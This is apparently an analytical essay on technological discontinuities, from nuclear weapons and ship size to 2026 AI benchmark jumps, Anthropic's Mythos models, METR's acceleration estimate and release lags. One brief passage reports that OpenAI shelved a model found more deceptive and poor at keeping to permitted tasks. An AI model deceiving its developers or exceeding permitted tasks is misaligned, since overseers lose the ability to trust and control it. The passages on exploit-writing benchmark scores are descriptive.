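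Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so even a perfectly hidden project could have had a head start of less than seven years. Secrecy can therefore account for less than seven of the 7,000 years. An observer with full access to the Manhattan Project would still have seen explosives improve more than a thousandfold with the first test.

Secrecy does explain why the bomb shocked the public, who learned in a day of something the project's scientists had worked towards for years. Better access would not have helped anyone at a much earlier date, though. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb, even physicists did not generally think it possible.

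The jump also depends on the metric. In 2014 dollars, each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 for TNT itself. AI Impacts had too little price history to measure a trend, but it saw no clear sign of progress in cost. It suggests this may be because people search hard for small improvements in whatever they care about most, so those metrics rise more smoothly. But a smooth metric can still miss an important change, such as the increase in energy per unit of weight that allowed a single aeroplane to destroy a city.

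Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and physicists believed the accepted theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin. Better access to the laboratories would not have helped outsiders predict this, because the people inside had not expected it either.

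Other jumps came when someone finally had a reason to build the technology. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that the researchers knew of was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the record jumped without a sudden advance in what engineers could build.

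### The choice of curve

The steamship *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because the researchers had no long record of civilian ships. If ship size grows exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. On another curve that fits the same warships well, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

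The other curve is a hyperbola. For cargo capacity $T$ at time $t$ it has the form

$$T = \left(\frac{1}{ct + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

so that $1/T^3$ falls in a straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. No ship from 1858 could therefore be more than 11 years early, however large it was. The figure of 11 years is the most the curve allows, and a ship twice as big would have scored about the same.

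Later history suggests that 11 years is too low. Nuño Sempere, who studied the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, found that no other passenger ship exceeded its length until 1899, 41 years later. But 400 years is far too long as a forecast of when other ships would catch up, because ships began to grow faster than the old exponential. Observers in 1858 didn't have the later data, so they could reasonably have chosen either curve, and their choice would have greatly changed how exceptional the ship seemed.

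Sempere found the same problem in records for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if travel time falls by a fixed amount each year, and 27.5 years ahead if it falls by a fixed percentage. The arrival of liners and trains, around 1870, was far ahead of trend on either assumption, by 740 and 1,986 years respectively.

### Jumps that begin a faster trend

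Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and around the jump of 1987 the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

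The method produces some of this pattern. Suppose a technology gains one unit a year, then speeds up to ten a year without any jump, and the next data point comes five years later. The technology has gained 50 units in that time, or 50 years of progress at the old rate, so the method counts a 45-year discontinuity. The researchers also usually didn't adopt a faster trend after a single surprising point, so the next point could count as a jump too. With sparse data, a change of pace alone looks like a discontinuity followed by a change of pace.

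The figure of 14 out of 15 also can't be used to estimate how likely faster progress is after a jump, because it covers only trends that changed pace. Of the 20 trends with discontinuities, 14 had one that coincided with a change of pace. But most of those 20 had several discontinuities, so the chance that any particular jump marks the start of a faster period could be much lower than 14 in 20.

A trend can also speed up without a jump that the method detects. The land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164, but the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the overall linear trend.

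### How common jumps are

The researchers found a large robust discontinuity in 32% of their trends. They had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The selection also leans toward trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. There were sixteen of these, and they had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends that track how well a product does its main job had two. Four of the ten largest events come from records for crossing the Atlantic, where jumps are especially likely because a vehicle can't set a record until it has the range to cross.

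Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Of the 50 technologies, 12 (24%) had a discontinuity that seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter method.

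This sample is better, but the measurement is weaker, because Sempere did not fit trends to data for each technology and acknowledged that someone with an interest in discontinuities may see too many of them. The guess of one third is also doubtful. According to a reply from the AI Impacts side, both projects had examined eight of the same technologies, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of them, all large and robust. That share is close to Sempere's guess, but eight cases are too few to settle it. Several of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are also broad enough to contain many separate trends.

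Another commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* objected to the whole approach. The commenter argued that with enough archives and hindsight, someone can find a metric on which almost any development was smooth, but that this matters little if only a few specialists were watching that metric. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether the change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it, for example whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs.

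Sempere replied with the example of radar, which improved through several versions during the Second World War. He still classed it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast, and noted that radar greatly reduced the effectiveness of German submarines. The commenter's question concerns surprise, so answering it requires evidence of what each group knew and expected. AI Impacts collected data on the technologies, and its case studies include some evidence of knowledge and expectations only incidentally.

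### Ten years is too coarse for AI

The ten-year threshold requires a much larger jump in a fast trend than in a slow one. Cotton gins before 1747 improved so slowly that a gin only 0.5% better than the last would have been ten years ahead of the trend. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A ten-year discontinuity would then be a jump from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 100,000 years.

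Commenters on Sempere's study worked through a similar case, a secret Manhattan Project for AI. One estimated in 2020 that such a project might cost a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. At the rate the largest training runs were then growing, that jump would equal slightly less than four years of progress, and AI Impacts would not have listed it even as a moderate discontinuity.

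The lack of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition is therefore weak evidence about the leaps people now argue over. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the earlier trend. A lead that short could matter in AI, but it would not show up in most of the historical records, where data points are often years apart.

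## Sudden jumps in AI benchmark scores

New AI benchmark scores come out every few weeks, so they can show a lead of a few months that most historical records would miss. But scores can also jump, or fail to jump, because of how a test counts success, how hard its questions are, or how much computing power a developer uses for each answer.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability $p^{20}$:

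| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

Accuracy rises by the same amount in each row, but success roughly triples. One more point of accuracy adds only 0.3 points of success at 0.80, but about 8 points at 0.95. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would see almost no change for a long time, then a leap. Real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so their steps are not independent, but scores on long, strictly graded tasks still tend to follow this pattern.

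One of Anthropic's hacking tests shows the effect in real scores. The model receives a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and tries to turn one into an *exploit*, a program that uses a flaw to take control. It gets half credit for partial control and full credit for a working exploit. Anthropic published both figures for four models, listed here from weakest to strongest and not by date:

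| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

From row to row, partial control rises by 26, 34 and 18 points, while working exploits rise by 1, 8 and 62. The same trials look like fairly steady progress in one column and a sudden jump in the other. Someone studying how models improve learns more from partial control, but a company defending its software cares about the jump in working exploits, because a partial exploit does no damage.

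The test also has less variety than one might expect from 250 trials. Anthropic found that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. A model that learns to exploit those two bugs can go from failing nearly every trial to succeeding in most of them. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed both bugs, so the bugs do not explain its whole lead.

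### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this kind of scoring well before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. If abilities really appear this way, a developer that moves to a larger model could get a technical jump that it could not have predicted from its smaller models.

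Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of these leaps. When they retested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and counted the wrong digits in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sharp rise became a smooth one. Using many more questions, they also found that even the smaller models got some answers exactly right, though too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent leaps came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

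Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look like emergence. The two sides disagreed mainly over how many cases this explained. Strict scoring can't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that even under smooth scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold.

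A smooth measure helps forecasters predict jumps only if they choose it beforehand and know roughly what level of it brings success. Someone who knows that accuracy per step has risen from 0.85 to 0.90 can predict the jump at 0.95. Finding a smooth measure afterwards shows that the jump was predictable in principle, but not that anybody could have predicted it at the time.

### Ceilings, hardware and effort

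A test can also hide a jump. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from the hacking benchmark Cybench in each of ten attempts, so a more capable model could not have scored higher. METR's time horizon had a similar limit because its longest task took 30 hours. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated from other scores that Mythos Preview's horizon would be around 40 hours.

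Differences in equipment can also distort scores. One Anthropic test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and for months the company ran it on whichever type of processor was available. Anthropic discovered this in June 2026 and repeated the test on fixed hardware. Mythos Preview's result rose from a 42-fold speed-up to 61-fold, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, at about 30-fold. The inconsistent hardware had hidden much of the jump between the two models, making Mythos Preview's advantage look like 41% instead of 98%.

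The same fault could have created a false jump two months later. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested only on the fixed hardware, achieved a 70-fold speed-up. That is 64% higher than the figure first published for Mythos Preview, but only 14% higher than the corrected figure.

Scores also depend on effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much worse on this test than Opus 4.7, with an average speed-up of 33-fold against 51-fold. It usually stopped after one round of further improvements because it judged the result good enough, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The average fell mostly because the model stopped sooner, but from the averages alone this would have looked like a loss of ability.

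### OpenAI's o3 and the price of an answer

The amount of computing power behind each answer mattered even more in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees how a few grids of coloured squares change and must work out the rule. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had scored about a third at most. In tests by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing power. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, no earlier model had scored above 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3.

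Part of o3's ARC-AGI score came from spending more on computation. In the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, for about $20 per puzzle. In the expensive setting it made 1,024 attempts and scored about 12 points higher. The gap between the top score and that of a model that answers once therefore reflects both better reasoning and a larger budget. But even the cheaper setting more than doubled o1's best result, so the budget explains only part of the gain. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles.

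The December records overstated what the public would soon be able to use, because OpenAI never released the version of o3 that set them. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured it at 53% on the model's medium setting, and Epoch AI measured it at about 10% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a more elaborate set-up, or a different selection of problems to get its higher score.

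Later models nonetheless far exceeded both records. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same ARC-AGI test at about $12 a puzzle, compared with roughly $4,500 for o3's most expensive run. By September 2026, the best FrontierMath score had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). So o3 was part of the faster trend that Epoch AI dates from 2024, not a fluke. Both tests are now too close to their maximum scores to show another jump of that size.

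### Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people could consult indexes of many benchmarks, so a single benchmark was less likely to mislead them. One such index, the AECI, drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. But Anthropic based its trend only on those of its own models that had set a new high, which left eight data points up to Opus 4.6.

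Anthropic measured the speed-up by fitting one straight line to the models before a chosen break point and another to those after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5 (a ratio of 1.86), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 (a ratio of 4.28).

The two results differ so much because the same jump is spread over different lengths of time. Suppose an index rises by $r$ points a year and also makes a single jump of $J$ points. If $T$ years pass between the break point and the latest model, the apparent speed-up is

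$$\frac{rT + J}{rT} = 1 + \frac{J}{rT}$$

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about 4.4 months after releasing Opus 4.5 and two months after releasing Opus 4.6. If the break point is set at the release of Opus 4.5, a jump of 5.8 points above a trend of 15.6 points a year looks like a speed-up of 2.0 times. If it is set at the release of Opus 4.6, the same jump looks like a speed-up of 3.2 times. Anthropic's own figures are further apart because real scores scatter around the trend line. A break point one week before the announcement would have given a speed-up of about 20 times. None of these figures can show how fast the next model will improve, since they all rest on one new data point.

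Because a line fitted to few points is unreliable, Anthropic recalculated the index as of each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a trend break at the time. It also recalculated the index with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It concluded that the line bent upwards at Mythos Preview, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look better or worse.

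Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted one line through the earlier frontier models, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which is within the normal error. The 5.8-point gap equals about five months of progress at that slope, or a little over four months at the earlier fit's slope of 15.7 points a year.

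The public could therefore buy a model that was on trend while reading about an unreleased one that was well ahead of the trend. Anthropic conceded that the model it released, Claude Opus 4.7, did not match Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

### A larger jump in hacking

Mythos Preview was further ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws than in general ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that its lead in exploiting flaws was about seven months. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding such flaws in practice.

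Anthropic's own tests show a similar difference. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a rough description, scores rose in modest steps, from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 73% for Opus 4.7, 79% for Opus 4.8 and 83% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for stages on the way to an exploit, Opus 4.7 averaged 3.7, Opus 4.8 5.5 and Mythos Preview 9.9. Because ExploitBench gives partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring alone can't explain the jump to 9.9.

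Strict scoring makes the jump look much larger, though. In a later round of the same benchmark, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 averaged about twice as many points as Opus 4.8 but produced 132 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8.

The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. In an internal Anthropic test, models searched fully patched open-source software with no hints about where a flaw might be. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 77% of targets, and Opus 4.8 did so in 38.5%. The gain is large, but many crashes are useless to an attacker, and someone still has to sort through them.

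The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. Small gains at each step can be enough to make a model the first to finish such a long chain. The same paper judges that the model's results on narrower hacking challenges fit either an on-trend model or one several months ahead. The simulated networks that outside testers used also lacked active defences, and Mythos Preview failed to complete another one based on industrial control systems.

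### Competing explanations for the jump

Mythos Preview was probably much larger than its predecessors. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A developer can rarely repeat such an increase within a few months, so if size explains the jump in scores, we should expect only a single jump. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the on-trend score of Opus 4.7 as support for this explanation, and Opus 4.8 later scored close to the earlier trend too.

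There are two difficulties with attributing the jump to model size. First, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that Anthropic had used about $10^{27}$ operations to train Mythos Preview, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. If he is right, the training run was unusually large only for Anthropic. Second, in July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend line, level with Mythos 5. If Opus 5 is the smaller of the two, as Anthropic's tiers suggest, size alone cannot explain the new level. Size may still have been the original cause, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers.

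Tuning to Anthropic's internal tests could also have raised the score, but Mythos Preview did well on tests written outside Anthropic too. Outside researchers gave it an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key ideas, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 5.8 points, though one problem is too little evidence to estimate how many it might explain.

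People outside Anthropic also tried converting the AECI scores to Epoch AI's public scale. One conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161, roughly on trend for the industry as a whole. It used Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent test, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found at least one older model whose converted score did not match its public one. If the conversion is roughly right, Anthropic may have been behind and caught up. Its models would then have made a real jump, while the best system in the world improved about as fast as before.

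An unusually early announcement may explain part of the jump. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale, then released a model of the same class to the public two months later, in June. If June was the normal time to reveal such a model, the early announcement explains about 2.3 of the 5.8 points, based on the old trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview would have been on the old line only if Anthropic had waited until September to announce it.

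Dating every model by internal use doesn't remove the jump either, unless the earlier models' delays between internal use and release were far longer than Mythos Preview's six weeks. If their average delay was one month, Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend line grows from 5.8 points to 6.2, and if it was three months, the lead shrinks to 4.0. The lead disappears only if the average was about six and a half months. METR's dates of internal use provide some evidence about that average.

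The most consequential explanation is that progress itself had sped up, perhaps because AI was helping to build AI. Anthropic argued against AI assistance as the cause, partly because only earlier, weaker models had been available to help build Mythos Preview. Staff who used Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive on average. But the company estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports Greenblatt's more sceptical estimate that staff were really about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Progress could still have sped up for other reasons, such as more computing power or better human research.

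### One jump or a faster trend

The AECI scores that Anthropic published between June and September 2026 show whether later models ran parallel to the old line or kept pulling away from it:

| Model | Announced or released | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
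| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Mythos Preview's score is lower here than the score of about 161 on Anthropic's April chart because the company recalculates the whole scale when it adds data. The 2.4-point gain from April to June almost exactly matches two months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic read this as the old trend line "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and found the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, though METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

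The next three months brought even less change. The best released models scored 162 in September. If scores had kept rising from April at the old pace, the best would have been between 164 and 165, compared with about 171 at 28.8 points a year and about 187 at 67.4. The wide intervals leave room for somewhat faster growth, but up to September Anthropic's released models look like a single jump followed by ordinary or even slow progress. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview and sees no sign of further acceleration.

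However, a company can make progress that doesn't show in its released models. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic mentions two other models that it had assessed in August and did not plan to release, and early signs of a possible acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's study used internal data and found a faster pace, but METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused it.

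A single jump would account for part of METR's figure. Over one year, a jump of 5.8 points on top of a 13.6-point trend looks like a speed-up of about 1.4 times, even if the pace is the same before and after it. The jump would have to be roughly six points larger to match METR's central estimate of 1.9, but it is large enough to explain the lower part of METR's uncertainty range. The estimate therefore makes a trend break at Anthropic more likely without ruling out a single jump.

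The public ECI covers all developers and gives stronger evidence of a recent change. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169 and above the earlier trend. If the conversion that put Mythos Preview at 161 in April was right, the usual pace would have taken the frontier to about 169 by November, which would put Fable 5.2 about five points, or four months, ahead.

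OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later. Because two developers reached the same level at nearly the same time, the result is unlikely to come from a fluke at one company or from tuning to one company's tests. Anthropic catching up with the industry cannot explain it either, since the industry's best score itself rose above trend. A faster trend now seems more likely than it did in September, but both models appeared in the same month, so it is too early to tell whether the faster pace will last.

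METR's time horizons do not show the same change. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly a tenfold increase each year. On a new and harder set of tasks, the horizons of public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. This growth is no faster than METR's earlier estimates. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 109 days using its previous set of tasks.

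METR's January revision shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, although none of the models had changed. The trend rose from about tenfold to about seventeenfold growth a year. The choice of tasks could therefore fully explain a difference of 20 days between the January and November figures, as well as the absence of a visible speed-up.

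The times that METR assigns to its tasks are another source of error. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people or none had completed. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current rate. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, however, it underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert, and therefore how fast the horizon has been growing. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

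## The delay between building a model and showing it

Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's old trend would disappear if the company had typically used its earlier models in-house for about six and a half months before releasing them. Checking this requires knowing when staff began using each model widely and when it was released. Developers announce release dates but rarely say when wide internal use began, so most evidence about release lags comes from passing remarks and one outside investigation of Anthropic.

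### AlphaGo, GPT-4 and ChatGPT

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016, when it published a paper about the program. For more than three months, anyone who said that computers were still years away from beating a professional was wrong, because one already had. The announcement also showed outsiders an old version, since AlphaGo had kept improving after October. Many Go players studied the October games and expected Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, to beat AlphaGo in March, but he lost four games out of five.

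OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the Redwood Research essay *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders give this seven-month gap as one of the big examples of insiders knowing about a capability before everyone else. But some people used GPT-4 for five weeks before its official release without knowing it, because Microsoft put the model behind the chat feature of its Bing search engine in February 2023 and confirmed only in March which model it was.

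ChatGPT came out during those seven months, in November 2022. OpenAI had added a chat window to a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which programmers had been able to use for months, so the launch revealed almost no hidden progress. According to Buck and Anders, the reaction surprised even the people who had worked on it. OpenAI's staff knew what the model could do but did not foresee how many people would care once they could try it for free. OpenAI had finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, before ChatGPT launched. When GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, it looked like a second leap in quick succession.

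The essay's other big example is the reasoning model o1. An early form of the work, known as Q\*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Buck and Anders count this as ten months of secrecy, but Q\* was an early research result, not a finished model. The ten months measure how long outsiders waited to learn about the method. The time from wide internal use to release was presumably shorter.

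GPT-4's seven months have a similar problem, because they start at the end of training, when OpenAI still had months of adjustment and testing ahead, whereas Mythos Preview's six weeks start when staff began to use it widely. Comparing the two numbers therefore does not show that lags have shrunk. Vague dates also make lags harder to measure. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of that model, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not specify which one he meant, so the delay between training and release could have been anything from two months to nine.

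### Dates for recent models

There is little record of this delay for 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the company's launches on a chart of how much code its engineers produce. Mythos Preview is the only model on the chart with separate markers for internal access and its public debut.

Dates for some later models come from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (新智元, 2026), the assessment's appendix lists four models that Anthropic had not released. One dates from 2022, and the other three finished training between July and October 2026. The table also includes GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released to the public.

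| Model | Inside the company | What outsiders got | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide use from 24 February 2026 | Test results on 7 April; general release of a model of the same class on 9 June | 6 weeks to the results, 15 weeks to the release |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Finished training in July 2026 | METR's assessment on 5 November | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Finished training in August or September 2026 | METR's assessment on 5 November | 1 to 3 months |
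| Anthropic's Model 4 | Finished training in September or October 2026 | METR's assessment on 5 November | Up to 2 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for release in October 2026 | News on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it | No release |

Only Mythos Preview has a documented date for the start of wide internal use. The public learned how capable it was six weeks after that date. It took fifteen weeks for the public to get access to a similar model, though some organisations received Mythos Preview itself in April.

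Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. If the shelved model's ability lay between those of the models before and after it, the public saw a single larger step, while OpenAI's staff had seen two smaller ones.

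Governments can lengthen the delay too. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the US government used export controls to hold up Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The essay raises the concern that such measures, though well meant, widen the gap between internal and public models.

Shelved models also bias any average of release lags. A model that is never released has no release lag, so the average excludes it, however far ahead of the public models it was. A developer could release its weaker models within days, keep its best one private for a year, and still have a very short average lag.

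### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids this bias because it includes models that Anthropic never released. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, so it judged them by Anthropic's records and about fifteen interviews with staff.

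With models dated by internal use, AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team's overall judgement, which was not unanimous, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting it to tasks with checkable answers.

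A ratio of 1.9 could still come from a single jump in the middle of the year. Anthropic's August risk report had suggested a one-off step like this, due to new tools and new ways of testing. METR checked this by making two forecasts from the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models. One assumed a single step followed by the old pace, and the other assumed a lasting faster pace. METR compared both forecasts with the scores of four newer models (Model 2, Model 3, Claude Opus 5.5 and Model 4). 新智元 reports that the forecast of a lasting speed-up missed by 1.9 points and the forecast of a single step by 3.9. The lasting speed-up did better in 81% of the resamples.

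Up to September, Anthropic's released models appeared to show one jump at Mythos Preview followed by ordinary progress. Mowshowitz concedes that this was a valid reading of the released models, but argues that no one can maintain it once the internal models are included. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Secrecy had hidden the faster pace rather than created a false leap, so a careful outsider who had read everything public could have mistaken a trend break for a single jump.

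METR's test is fairly good evidence of a trend break, but it rests on four models, and roughly one resample in five favoured the single step. The benchmarks are also running out of room. Model 4 got more than half the answers right on every one of the 15 benchmarks it took, and METR found that three of these contained broken or excessively hard questions. Dropping those three raised the model's score from 178.6 to 179.7. (These scores are not comparable with the ones in Anthropic's system cards. METR's list puts Mythos 5.1 at 172.5, while Anthropic's September figure was 162.0, so the two must come from different versions of the scale.)

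METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, because that growth had slowed since October 2025. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration a year later. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Staff who voted in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October, up from about 5 times in June. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

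Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's stronger reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Bot Mutiny lists other things that METR saw and could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing material includes a table forecasting the scores of Anthropic's next models, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the next release was a jump or matched the company's expectations.

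METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds. METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

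### Why 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.4 across developers

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The earlier figures may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

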